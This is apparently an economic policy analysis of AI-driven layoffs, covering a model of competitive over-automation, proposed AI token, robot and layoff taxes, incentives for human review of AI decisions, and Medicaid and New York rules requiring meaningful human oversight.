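In the model, N identical firms sell the same product at the same price and share customers' spending equally. Each firm chooses what fraction of its tasks to give to AI. The choice depends on three quantities besides N:

- The saving per automated task, s, is the wage minus the cost of the AI.
- The demand loss, ℓ, is the spending that all the firms together lose when one worker is out of a job.
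- The integration cost, k, measures how quickly automation gets harder. Once a firm has automated a fraction a of its tasks, the next one costs an extra ka to integrate.

In the paper's example, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income on the firms' product, and new jobs or public support replace 30 percent of the income that displaced workers lose. If the wage is $100 a task, s is $70. Each displaced worker has $70 less to spend and would have spent half of it on the product, so ℓ is $35.

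Suppose there are ten firms and k is $100. A firm that automates a task bears a tenth of the $35 in lost demand, or $3.50, and its rivals bear the rest. It keeps automating until integrating the next task costs $66.50, which happens at 66.5 percent of its tasks. If the ten firms decided together, they would count the full $35 and stop at 35 percent.

In general, each firm automates (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, but the firms' total profit would be highest if each automated (s − ℓ)/k, provided both fractions lie between 0 and 1. With very many firms, each one's share of the loss is close to zero, so each automates 70 percent of its tasks, twice the fraction that would maximize total profit.

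The table shows a firm's profit per task in the ten-firm example, compared with a market where nobody uses AI.

| | The other nine automate 35% | The other nine automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +$6.13 | −$3.80 |
| This firm automates 66.5% | +$11.09 | +$1.16 |

A firm earns $4.96 more by automating 66.5 percent, whatever the others do, so all ten do it and each earns $1.16. If all ten had held back, each would have earned $6.13, and workers' income would have fallen by 25 percent instead of 47. The firms in the model understand all of this, so better information wouldn't help them.

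### The correcting tax

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a Pigouvian tax, which charges firms for the harm they impose on others. That harm is ℓ(1 − 1/N) per automated task, or $31.50 with ten firms. The tax reduces the gain from automating a task from $66.50 to $35, so each firm stops after automating 35 percent of its tasks.

A government doesn't need to get the tax rate exactly right. The firms' joint loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual and best levels of automation, so a tax at half the correct rate would still recover three-quarters of that loss.

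Firms might oppose the tax anyway. At 35 percent automation, a firm would pay about $11 per task position, counting both human and automated tasks. That would leave it $4.90 worse off than with no AI, compared with $1.16 better off in the untaxed race. It gains only if the government returns the money in a way that doesn't depend on how much the firm automates. If the government spends the money on retraining instead, displaced workers recover more of their income, so ℓ falls and the tax can fall too.

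### Why other policies leave a gap

The model treats a universal basic income as an equal payment to everyone from general revenue. This raises what people spend regardless of what any one firm does. It adds the same amount to all four figures in the table, so a firm still earns $4.96 more by automating more. It could make matters worse if higher profits attracted new firms, because each firm would then bear a smaller share of the lost demand.

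A profit tax fails for a similar reason. If the government takes 25 percent of profit, a firm keeps 75 percent of whatever it earns, so the most profitable choice before the tax is still the most profitable after it.

Retraining does change the choice, because workers who find good new jobs keep spending. If they recovered 60 percent of their lost income instead of 30 percent, ℓ would fall to $20 and the gap between actual and best automation would shrink from 31.5 percentage points to 18. Full recovery would close the gap. If displaced workers ended up in jobs that paid more than their old ones, firms would automate too little, and the best policy in the model would be a subsidy instead of a tax.

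Giving workers a share of profits helps much less. Sharing 20 percent of profits would reduce the gap only from 31.5 points to 31.2, and sharing all of them would still leave 28.6 points. Workers spend only half of what they receive on the product, and most of that goes to rival firms. For the same reason, no firm would share profits voluntarily. With ten firms, one that gave its workers an extra dollar would get back about five cents in sales.

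An agreement among some of the firms would also solve only part of the problem. If M of the N firms maximize their combined profit, they count M/N of the demand loss. If five of ten firms did this, they would automate 52.5 percent. That exceeds the joint optimum by 17.5 points, half of the maximum gap, ℓ/k. The other five would stay at 66.5 percent.

Like the freight firms' pledge, the agreement mostly rewards firms that stay out. In this example, each member would earn $2.14 per task position, while outsiders would earn $3.61 without restraining themselves. A member that left would earn $2.63 even if the other four continued with a smaller agreement. Firms would also struggle to check how much their partners had automated and couldn't easily undo a rival's automation after discovering it.

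### How far to trust the model

The original abstract, from March 2026, said that only an automation tax could correct the problem. That claim was too strong even within the model, since full replacement of lost income would also work. So would a legal limit of 35 percent on automation, which the paper doesn't discuss. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, quotes a later version of the abstract that omits "only".

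Prices are a bigger problem for the claim that workers and owners both lose. In the basic model, AI replaces workers without changing output, so when people spend less, the price falls and customers still buy everything the firms make. The model counts profits and wages in dollars but not what customers gain from paying less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this omission in a version where AI also raises output. There, firms automate even more to take market share from each other, and the correcting tax is higher.

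The size of the tax also depends heavily on the assumption that workers spend half their income on the firms' product. That may be reasonable if the "sector" is a large part of the economy, but freight workers don't spend half their pay on freight. If they spent 1 percent of their pay on it, ℓ would be 70 cents and the tax would be at most 70 cents. The rest of the lost spending would hurt other industries, which is why Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say a single-sector model understates the harm. Working out the right tax would then require estimates for the whole economy, not just the taxed industry.

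The model also covers only one period, so it leaves out the better jobs that displaced workers may find over time. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that layoffs haven't yet reached the scale at which the predicted damage would be visible, and they describe the problem as a vulnerability, not an active crisis. They suggest looking for industries where mass layoffs coincide with falling profits, since cheaper production should normally raise profits. Customer support is one candidate because thousands of firms there are replacing staff at once.

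The basic-income activist Scott Santens accepts the case for the tax but disputes the paper's treatment of basic income. In *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*, Santens (2026) proposes exempting firms that share their gains through a four-day week at full pay, lower prices or payments to displaced workers. The payments would directly reduce the demand loss. The exemption for lower prices looks much easier to exploit, because competition often forces firms to cut prices after they automate, and they could qualify without keeping any workers.

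### If firms survive instead of choosing

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that firms calculate what is best for them. Ganz compares their argument to Marx's idea that competition forces firms to do what they must to survive, even when it undermines the economy they all depend on. Marx's idea is closer to selection, but "The AI Layoff Trap" doesn't model some types of firm outgrowing others. The rest of this argument extends the paper's model and isn't one of its results.

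Suppose firms put their after-tax profit into expansion, as in the freight example, where the firm with reviewers earned $10 a job and the other earned $20.

| Annual growth | No tax | 50% profit tax | $12 charge on each unreviewed job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with reviewers | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Firm without reviewers | 20% | 10% | 8% |

The profit tax halves the gap between the two firms but leaves the firm without reviewers ahead. That firm would have about 70 percent of their combined business after twenty years instead of ten. The tax also can't protect the firm with reviewers in a price war, since that firm would lose $2 on every job and have no profit to tax. The charge on unreviewed jobs puts the firm with reviewers ahead because it exceeds the $10 cost of review. It also raises the cost of an unreviewed job to $92, so the firm without reviewers can no longer profitably cut its price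 to $88.

Selection also changes the result of the layoff model itself. If one firm automates a fraction a of its tasks and another automates b, the first firm's profit per task position exceeds the second's by

s(a − b) − (k/2)(a² − b²)

The demand loss ℓ doesn't appear, because lost spending reduces both firms' revenue equally. The firm that grows fastest relative to its rivals therefore automates s/k, or 70 percent, even with only two firms. If the two firms instead calculated their own profits, each would count only its half of the demand loss and stop at 52.5 percent.

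An equal profit tax shrinks the difference in profits but leaves the fastest-growing firm at 70 percent automation. A charge of τ per automated task changes that level to (s − τ)/k. To reach the joint optimum under selection, the charge must equal the full ℓ, $35, because a firm's own share of the loss doesn't slow its growth relative to rivals. With ten firms, that is only slightly more than the paper's $31.50, but with two it is twice the $17.50 that would be enough for firms that calculate. Two secure firms might both survive for decades however much they automate, so this difference may matter less in practice.

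### Lost demand is a different harm from lost control

A tax designed to protect consumer spending may do little for human oversight. Both freight firms use AI to pick carriers, so a tax on every automated task would cost them the same amount and would not change the second firm's $10 advantage. To favor firms that review the AI's work, the government would have to tax only tasks that nobody reviews, as in the table. Firms could then avoid the tax by paying someone to sign without reviewing, and inspectors would again have to look for nominal oversight.

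The size of the tax also doesn't depend on the danger of unsupervised decisions. If every displaced worker quickly found an equally well-paid job, ℓ would be zero and so would the tax, even if no human supervised any of the AI systems that replaced them. If AI became easy enough to integrate that k fell from $100 to $35, automating every task would maximize the firms' total profit. The correct tax would still be $31.50, but it wouldn't save any jobs. A planner who also cared about workers' income would set a higher tax, but still wouldn't base it on that danger.

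Even when the tax works as intended, it doesn't determine which tasks people keep. Firms in the model automate the easiest tasks first. Approving a loan or rejecting a job applicant may be easy to automate, while unloading a lorry is hard, so the tax could preserve a lot of human work while leaving people with very little authority.

### How large should a robot tax be?

Other economists have argued for robot taxes because of inequality. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) studies an economy where automation keeps getting cheaper and some people in routine jobs can no longer move into other work. It finds that the government should tax robots while those people are still working and stop once they have retired, because younger workers can choose their occupations knowing that automation is coming.

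A temporary tax makes sense for helping a particular generation, but firms with human reviewers would lose their protection when it ended. Guerreiro and colleagues also describe a substantial loss of efficiency from combining a robot tax with a more progressive version of the current income tax. A better-designed income tax could reduce inequality with less loss of efficiency, though it wouldn't necessarily make keeping reviewers cheaper relative to dropping them.

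In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2023) derive formulas for the best tax on a technology from evidence about how it affects people with different incomes. They estimate that the best tax on robots is between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*. They also find that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises. They conclude that technological progress is always welcome in their model, even when the technology should be taxed.

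The layoff model's tax is far larger, at 105 percent ($31.50 on a task that costs $30 to automate). The comparison is rough, because one tax applies to the value of a robot and the other to the cost of a task. But a 3.7 percent tax on the same task would be only $1.11, and firms save $70 by automating it, so the tax would deter hardly any of them. At least on Costinot and Werning's estimates, concern about inequality alone wouldn't justify a tax large enough to reverse the advantage of delegation.

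Theory specific to AI is less settled. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that taxing AI becomes worthwhile when people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones, and suggests this could happen soon. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, by contrast, would tax automation even if the government cared only about firms' profits.

A government would still have to measure the automation it taxed. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites earlier doubts about whether officials could define and administer a robot tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that payroll records, purchasing records and mandatory reports could give a good enough estimate of how much each firm has automated. But it is hard to tell from payroll records whether a worker was replaced by AI or dismissed because business was slow, and a new firm that never employed anyone has no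 layoffs to count. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing tokens instead, rates a corporation tax as easy to audit and an automation levy as hard.

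## Taxes on AI tokens, robots and layoffs

American lawmakers and policy groups proposed many taxes on AI in 2026. *34 Ways to Tax AI*, by the director of AI policy at a Vanderbilt University policy group (Ramzanali, 2026), sorts 34 possible taxes by who would pay them and doesn't recommend any one over the rest. Governments have already proposed or enacted some of them. Ten would fall on data centers, two on chips, three on data, and ten on AI companies and their products. Five are general reforms such as a higher corporate income tax. The other four would charge employers directly: a robot tax, a layoff tax, a surcharge for displaced workers, and equal tax treatment of labor and capital.

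Employers decide whether a person or an AI system does a task, so a tax on anyone else affects that decision only if it raises employers' costs. Some prominent proposals would hardly raise them. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly would draw on tech companies' profits to address job losses (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, 2026). Either proposal could fund help for workers, but automating a task would cost employers about the same as before.

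### Tokens

Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a token tax, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, on August 6, 2026. It applies to companies that develop, modify or sell access to large AI models. Each year a company would calculate two amounts and pay the higher one:

- 2 percent of the market value of the tokens its models process
- 3 percent of its revenue from AI services, including certain deals with affiliated companies

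Those rates apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less, and they increase as unemployment rises above that. The bill uses the U-4 unemployment rate, according to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary on a site that tracks legislation. U-4 includes people who have given up looking for work because they think there are no jobs for them. The tax would start a year after the bill became law. The bill exempts some research and nonprofit uses and would let the Treasury suspend the tax in an extraordinary national emergency.

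The revenue would pay for a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to local governments, schools, nonprofits and others to hire people in fields such as child care and housing. A person would have to perform the main duties of each job. The grants would support human work, but they wouldn't help a private lender or insurer pay for reviewers.

The bill is still far from becoming law. The House referred it to two committees, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). A fourth Democrat, Ro Khanna, signed on in late August, but PRIA lists no recorded votes. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will expire and Casar will have to reintroduce it.

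Others have supported the idea in less detail. Bill Gates called for taxes on tokens and robots in August 2026, arguing that the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bill Gates proposes ‘Human Reserved’ jobs and a tax on AI tokens*). Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, wants a token tax on commercial uses of AI to fund apprenticeships (Roll Call, 2026, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*). Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes a 10 percent surcharge on what AI companies charge for tokens and says DuckDuckGo would be willing to pay it (*Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*).

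A token is often a word or part of a word, and an AI company might try to reduce a token tax by designing its model to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Under a flat tax per token, halving the number of tokens would halve the tax. Casar says in an interview that taxing the higher of two measures prevents this (New York Times newsletter, reposted in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens*, 2026). Taxing the tokens' value instead of their number also helps, because the same text should be worth the same amount however the model divides it.

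For ordinary sales, the revenue measure will usually determine the tax. A company with $100 million in AI revenue owes $3 million on that measure, and it owes more on the token measure only if the tokens were worth more than $150 million. That could happen if the company added AI to another product, such as an office-software subscription, without raising the price. Tax officials would then have to estimate what the tokens would have sold for, and the company would argue for a low figure.

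Employers could also stop buying tokens and run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on their own computers. Under Casar's bill, a company that does this owes the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). A company that replaces 50 clerks would probably owe it, but one that doubles its business without hiring 50 more could say it hasn't reduced anything. An inspector would need records of both staffing and computer use, and would have no token invoices to check because the model runs on a private server.

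A third way to avoid the tax is to buy computation from a provider abroad, so the tax depends on what the government can collect at the border.

Token taxes apply to supervised and unsupervised use alike, and they may even favor unsupervised use. Suppose one firm spends $30 on tokens for a task that nobody reviews. A firm with real oversight spends $36 on tokens for the same task, because its system also explains each decision, and $10 on a reviewer, for a total of $46. A 100 percent token tax raises the two totals to $60 and $82, so the gap between them grows from $16 to $22. At Casar's 3 percent rate, the gap grows by only 18 cents. A similar problem appeared in the simulated market that charged for tokens, where the surviving agents had cut the working that made their answers accurate.

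### Robots

Governments could tax robots per machine, by their value, or by the income they earn. Ramzanali lists a general robot tax that employers would pay, and separate taxes on robots' gross receipts and on robotaxis. Sanders has also proposed excise taxes on technology that automates work and an end to full tax deductions for equipment, according to the Tax Foundation, a research group that opposes both ideas.

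Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the American Action Forum, asks "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). If the tax were $1,000 per robot, a warehouse could buy one machine with four arms instead of four machines with one arm each. A tax on value would avoid that problem, but a manufacturer could then sell a $100,000 robot as a $40,000 machine and a $60,000 software license, which would eliminate 60 percent of the tax unless the law also covered the license. A buyer could also classify the machine as ordinary equipment, or hire a contractor that owns the robots. The doubts about robot taxes recorded in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* therefore seem reasonable.

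Taxing a specific kind of machine would be easier. A robotaxi has a license plate and makes trips that a city can count, so its owner would struggle to describe it as something else. But a narrow tax affects only one industry, and most decisions in insurance, hiring and lending don't involve a physical machine.

An employer would normally owe the same tax on a robot whether or not a person supervised it. Employing someone to supervise the robot would therefore add wages without reducing the tax.

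### Layoffs

A layoff tax would charge employers for dismissing people, perhaps only when AI was the reason. The employer would pay it directly, and a dismissal is easier to observe than a token or a robot. Two bills would improve records of AI-related layoffs without taxing them. One, introduced by Representative Sara Jacobs, a cosponsor of Casar's bill, would make large employers and federal agencies report these layoffs to the Labor Department, according to Osmonbekov. The other, the bipartisan AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor.

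An employer that can wait can shrink its staff without dismissing anyone, and so without owing a layoff tax. If 15 percent of a 100-person review team leaves each year and the firm hires no replacements, 52 people remain after four years and 20 after ten. The firm could also end a contract with an outside company whose employees did the reviewing, or blame the dismissals on weak sales.

Firms could not avoid a tax on every layoff by citing a cause other than AI, but the tax could hurt firms that kept people in charge. Suppose one lender has 100 loan officers and its competitor opens with none. The competitor charges less and takes half of the first lender's business, so the first lender has to dismiss 50 officers. It pays the tax on all 50, while the competitor pays nothing because it has never employed a loan officer. When AI spreads because firms that rely on it displace those that don't,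 a layoff tax falls partly on the firms that are already losing. The tax might also discourage firms from hiring reviewers, since they would have to pay to dismiss them later.

The layoff tax doesn't depend on how a firm supervises its AI afterwards. A firm that dismisses 90 of its 100 workers and keeps ten as careful reviewers pays for 90 dismissals, while a firm that lets all 100 leave gradually pays nothing, even though it has no one left to oversee the AI.

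### The tax gap between labor and capital

Governments could also change the ordinary taxes that make people more expensive than machines. Ramzanali writes that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor and, citing a 2020 paper by the economists Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, that US law taxes capital more lightly. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, says a company that replaces workers with machines pays less total tax than one that employs that many people. He thinks correcting this could work better than a new tax on computing, PYMNTS reports.

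The Tax Foundation disputes that the tax code favors automation, pointing out that firms can always deduct employees' pay in full but can't always do so for equipment. The two sides are partly talking about different taxes. A firm deducts both wages and AI fees from its taxable profit, so switching to AI gives it no advantage on that tax. But it owes payroll tax on a salary and not on an AI subscription.

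Equal treatment would help only where a person and AI already cost nearly the same. Suppose a person costs $100 for a task, including the 10 percent payroll tax that Weinberg assumes. Abolishing the tax would reduce that to about $91. This would save the job if AI cost $95, but not if it cost $30.

Changing the deductions for equipment would probably matter even less. Under a rule called bonus depreciation, firms can now write off the full price of much of their equipment immediately. Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden have proposed ending this for data centers, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. With a 21 percent corporate tax and 5 percent interest, writing off $100 of equipment at once is worth about $1.90 more than writing it off in equal parts over five years. A data center operator that passed this whole cost on to customers would raise its prices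 by less than 2 percent.

Operators could try to keep the deduction by describing an AI data center as an ordinary one. Employers that rent AI from them would still deduct the rental fees in full, so the change would affect employers only through higher prices. Those prices would be the same whether or not anyone checked the AI's work.

There is little evidence yet about how businesses would respond to these tax changes, and predictions conflict. Leddy quotes Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, who expects demand for AI to be strong enough that companies will build data centers without subsidies. Three Tax Foundation researchers warn that ending bonus depreciation for data centers could push investment overseas. If Lincicome is right, small increases in the cost of computing won't slow automation much either.

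### How large a tax would have to be

The layoff model's task costs $100 with a person and $30 with AI. A tax on the AI would have to exceed $70, or 233 percent, to make the person cheaper.

| Charge on a $30 AI task | Amount | AI's total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Casar's bill, 2% of token value | $0.60 | $30.60 |
| Casar's bill, 3% of AI revenue | $0.90 | $30.90 |
| Weinberg's 10% surcharge | $3.00 | $33.00 |
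| Charge that makes the costs equal | $70.00 | $100.00 |

These figures assume that all of the $30 goes to an AI company and that the company passes on the whole tax. If some of the $30 pays for the employer's own software staff, the tax is even smaller. Even with the layoff model's correcting tax of $31.50, AI would be much cheaper for this task.

Taxes on data centers would add little. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed charging larger data centers one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity they use. Leddy reports that this would raise $1.76 billion a year. If electricity cost ten cents per kilowatt-hour and made up $3 of the $30, the charge would add 30 cents.

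A small tax can still change decisions where AI is only slightly cheaper. If a person does a task for $100, Casar's 3 percent tax would keep the task with the person when AI costs between about $97 and $100, and Weinberg's 10 percent tax would do so from about $91. A small drop in AI's price could take a task out of that range. If AI's price for the $100 task fell from $30 to $15, Casar's tax would fall from 90 cents to 45 cents, while the charge needed to protect the person's job would rise from $70 to $85. Any tax set as a fixed percentage of AI's price weakens in this way.

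Casar's rate also rises with unemployment, so it would exceed 3 percent in a severe downturn. It would still have to rise almost eightyfold to reverse the advantage in this example.

The cost difference is much smaller if the aim is to keep a person reviewing the AI's work. With the freight firms' $10 reviewer, a charge of just over $10 on each unreviewed task would be enough to offset it. That is a rate of 33 percent, which is more than three times what Weinberg suggests but far below 233 percent.

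### A discount for supervised AI

None of the bills described here sets its rate by how closely people supervise the AI, and none of the 34 taxes that Ramzanali names has human supervision as its base. In an op-ed before the bill, Casar wrote that big corporations should pay a higher tax rate on the AI they use than individuals do. That would give corporations a reason to buy AI through small contractors, but no reason to supervise it.

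A discount for human review is easy to write into a tax law, but firms could get it without doing any real review. Suppose the government charged $12 for every task that nobody reviewed. Each task would cost $42, including the tax, at a firm without reviewers and $40 at a firm with real ones. A firm that paid someone 50 cents to sign each decision unread would spend only $30.50.

The signature saves the firm $9.50 compared with a real review. With a 4 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $237.50 per task caught to remove that gain. The discount would also require tax officials to judge whether a review was real, which they can't do from invoices. They would need evidence such as planted errors, as in the insurance case.

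A government could base the discount on how much the firm paid its reviewers. Pay would be harder to fake than a signature, because it appears in payroll records and the firm would have to spend the money. But a firm could relabel its clerks as reviewers, or pay real reviewers to approve cases faster than they could read them.

A uniform tax avoids these problems, since officials would have only to measure the tokens or revenue, but it doesn't reward oversight.

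### Objections to taxing AI

Economists were cool toward the robot tax Gates first proposed in 2017 because they thought it would tax productivity instead of protecting workers. The Cato Institute (2026) similarly argues that workers gain from investment. It cites a review in which 1 percent more capital per worker raises wages by about 3 percent. That figure looks too high, since a standard economic model in which capital earns a third of national income gives about a third of 1 percent. But the general objection to the tax doesn't depend on that figure. If a $71 tax makes a firm switch from AI that costs $30 back to a person who costs $100, society spends $70 more on the same result.

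This objection is strong against taxing AI heavily enough to keep whole jobs, but weaker against a charge on unreviewed work. A $10 review is worthwhile if it prevents more than $10 of harm on average, including harm to people who aren't the firm's customers. Keeping the whole task with a person would have to prevent more than $70. Casar doesn't deny that a token tax would slow automation. He replies that workers need the time and that the government should remove incentives to automate their jobs.

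Economists also dispute which uses of AI to tax. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) would distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use as productive capital. A tax on a bank's AI raises the cost of its loans, while a tax on personal chatbot subscriptions doesn't change how firms produce anything. Exempting business AI may be sensible for raising revenue, but it would leave untaxed much of the AI that replaces human judgment inside firms.

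In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel see a conflict between slowing AI and raising money. A tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves less to tax, so one that raises a lot of money probably can't slow AI much. They would rather tax income from capital more effectively, which they think would do more for workers and the national debt. Low revenue would matter less to a government that mainly wanted human oversight. A charge on unreviewed decisions would achieve that goal if every firm introduced real review, even though it would then raise nothing.

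Casar says the token tax in his bill would make big AI companies pay their fair share and help cancel the tax advantage of automating a job, but each dollar of the tax can do only one of these, depending on who bears it. Under a 10 percent tax on the $30 task, if the AI company raises its price to $33, the employer bears the tax and has slightly more reason to keep a person. If the company keeps its price at $30, it bears the tax itself and the employer's choice doesn't change. Gordon and Patel add that employers may also pass the cost on, which would spread it across the economy.

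Opponents also warn that a tax could send AI development abroad. Senator Mike Rounds told Roll Call that if America taxes AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". Casar answers that a country with mass unemployment isn't leading the world. That reply defends the purpose of the tax but doesn't explain how to stop a foreign competitor from avoiding it.

It is also unclear whether AI will mostly replace workers or make them more productive. In *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, Choi and Connell (2026) extend a standard model of automation and conclude that any fixed policy is too fragile, because it commits the government to one answer in advance. Casar's bill partly avoids this by linking its tax rate to unemployment. But unemployment also rises in recessions unrelated to AI, and the bill would then raise the tax on AI that was making workers more productive.

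For oversight, the link has the same weakness as the layoff model's tax. If a bank dismissed all its loan reviewers and they quickly found new jobs, the rate would stay at its minimum.

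## Government purchasing that requires human decisions

A government can also reward human oversight through its purchasing. If it buys only from firms whose staff actually review the AI's decisions, those firms get sales that their competitors can't. Firms that don't want to meet the condition can still sell to other customers, so the government doesn't have to regulate or tax the whole market. This also limits the policy, because a firm will hire reviewers only if the public contracts are worth more than the reviewers cost.

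### How much the contracts must be worth

Suppose a freight firm handles 1,000 jobs a year, 200 of them for the government. As before, a job costs $80 without review, a real review adds $10, and private customers pay $100. The extra margin on a public job is what the firm earns on it before review costs, minus what it would otherwise have earned with the same staff. The firm gains by accepting the government's condition if the total extra margin on its public jobs exceeds the total cost of reviewing every job the condition covers.

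If the condition covers the whole firm, reviews cost $10,000 a year. Only 200 jobs earn the extra margin, so the margin must exceed $50 per job to outweigh that cost. If the firm can set up a separate unit for public work, it reviews only those 200 jobs, which costs $2,000, and the margin need only exceed $10 per job.

| | Condition covers the whole firm | Separate unit allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of review | $10,000 | $2,000 |
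| Extra margin needed on each public job | $50 | $10 |
| Break-even public price if the staff would otherwise be idle | $130 | $90 |
| Break-even public price if they would otherwise do private jobs | $150 | $110 |

If the government pays the usual $100 and the staff would otherwise be idle, the extra margin is $20, so the firm would set up a separate unit but turn down a condition that covered all its work. At that price, only firms that do more than half their business with the government would accept a whole-firm condition.

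If running a separate unit cost $1,000 a year, the extra margin needed would rise from $10 to $15, still far below $50. Most firms would therefore separate their public work if they could. The government would get the reviews it paid for, but the other 800 jobs would go unreviewed and competition in the private market would continue as before.

A whole-firm condition could lead to much the same split. Suppose the government pays $155 and the firm agrees to review everything. If a competitor without reviewers started the $88 price war on private jobs, the firm would do better to give up private work or move it to a new company with the same owners. To prevent the move to a new company, the condition would have to cover every company under common ownership, and inspectors would need to find out who owned each one.

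Firms can also pretend to review. A firm that does 200 public jobs a year saves $1,900 by paying 50 cents for a signature on each job instead of $10 for a review. A customer has some advantages over a regulator because it can make access to the firm's records a condition of the contract and can take its business elsewhere, though the firm then loses only the value of that contract.

Suppose a firm caught pretending to comply loses five years of public work and has nothing else for those staff to do. At $100 a job, it earns $2,000 a year from honest public work, so it would lose $10,000. Inspectors must then catch 19 percent of firms that pretend to comply each year to make honesty pay. If the government pays $110 a job, the firm has twice as much to lose, and the required rate falls to 9.5 percent. If the government always accepts the lowest bid, firms have little to lose from being caught.

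### What states know about their Medicaid plans

Medicaid is American public health insurance for people with low incomes. Many states pay private insurers, called managed care plans, a fixed monthly amount for each member, so a plan usually keeps more money if it approves less care. States should have a lot of leverage over these insurers because nobody else in the state buys Medicaid coverage. An insurer that sells little else would have to apply a state's conditions to nearly all of its business, but a larger insurer that also covers private employers could keep careful reviewers for Medicaid alone.

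The Medicaid and CHIP Payment and Access Commission, which advises Congress on Medicaid, interviewed states, plans, software vendors, and representatives of providers and patients for *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a chapter of its June report. All the states and plans interviewed used some automation in prior authorization, mostly software that applies fixed clinical rules. Those that let software make decisions said that it only approves requests or refers them to a clinician, and that people make every denial on medical grounds. One state also lets software reject requests for administrative reasons, such as missing information.

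States have little way of checking this. No federal rule requires them to ask plans whether or how they use automation, and no state that MACPAC interviewed said it routinely checks. Some plans volunteer the information. Otherwise, a state may notice automation only when it changes figures such as the denial rate, so it would miss a tool that had wrongly denied the same share of requests since the plan's first day.

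The commissioners approved four recommendations on May 7, 2026, each by 17 votes to 0:

- The federal Medicaid agency, CMS, should tell states and plans that a person with suitable expertise must review and authorize every medical denial or reduction of care, based on the individual patient's needs.
- CMS should write a similar requirement into its rules for fee-for-service Medicaid, in which the state pays providers directly.
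- CMS should explain how states can use their existing audits and reports to oversee plans' automation.
- States should amend their contracts so that plans must disclose how they use automation, including how they test and oversee it.

Federal rules already require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make these denials in Medicaid managed care. MACPAC thinks this implies a human but notes that the wording doesn't explicitly exclude software. Fee-for-service Medicaid has no equivalent rule. The commission wants experts to catch denials caused by programming errors or by AI trained on patients unlike those in Medicaid. One patient advocate told it that a coding error in a state's algorithm had led to denials for large numbers of people.

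The evidence that automation increases denials is weaker. MACPAC cites a Senate investigation of a Medicare Advantage insurer whose denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022 as it introduced automation. Something else may have caused the rise, and no study has compared denial rates with and without automation.

States already have three ways to inspect plans, and MACPAC would adapt them instead of creating a new inspectorate.

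| Existing check | What a state could learn | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness review of a new plan | How the software works, from an on-site demonstration and interviews with staff | How reviewers behave once the plan is busy |
| Review by an outside quality organization | Whether the plan's policies and procedures follow the authorization rules | Whether denials were medically justified, which the reviewers don't have to assess |
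| Annual report to CMS | Each plan's denials and appeals, and its use of automation if the state adds that question | How carefully anyone read the requests |

The first two recommendations probably wouldn't change which plans prosper. Plans say that people already review their denials, so MACPAC expects few to need substantial changes, and the Congressional Budget Office expects no effect on direct federal Medicaid spending. A plan whose doctors sign denials without reading the files could give the same assurance as one whose doctors study every file. MACPAC warns that human reviewers may not be thorough, or that the way software presents a case may lead them to agree with the software.

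Disclosure would help more, but a plan could describe its software and testing truthfully while its doctors spent a second on each denial. None of the recommendations covers the time doctors spend or the use of planted errors. A state could require both in its contracts without waiting for a law like those on insurance denials. MACPAC's broad definition of automation would help because it includes simple rules-based software, so a plan couldn't leave a tool like Cigna's PxDx out of its disclosure by saying it isn't AI.

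The guidance might also speed up delegation. Some plans and states told MACPAC that they were holding back because CMS hadn't said what it allows, and MACPAC suggests confirming that software may approve requests. Plans could then approve requests more cheaply but would still need a clinician to deny them. That should favor patients as long as the clinician has to review each denial, at some cost to the plan, rather than just sign it.

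### New York's human-review rule

New York came close to making human review a general condition of public purchasing. The New York State Senate's *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act* (2023), known as the LOADinG Act, covered software used for public benefits or for anything else that materially affects people's rights, safety or welfare. It barred state agencies from using or buying such software without "continued and operational meaningful human review". Reviewers had to be trained, understand the software's limits and be able to change its decisions. The act didn't specify how much time they needed for each case, so an overworked reviewer with full authority might have satisfied it.

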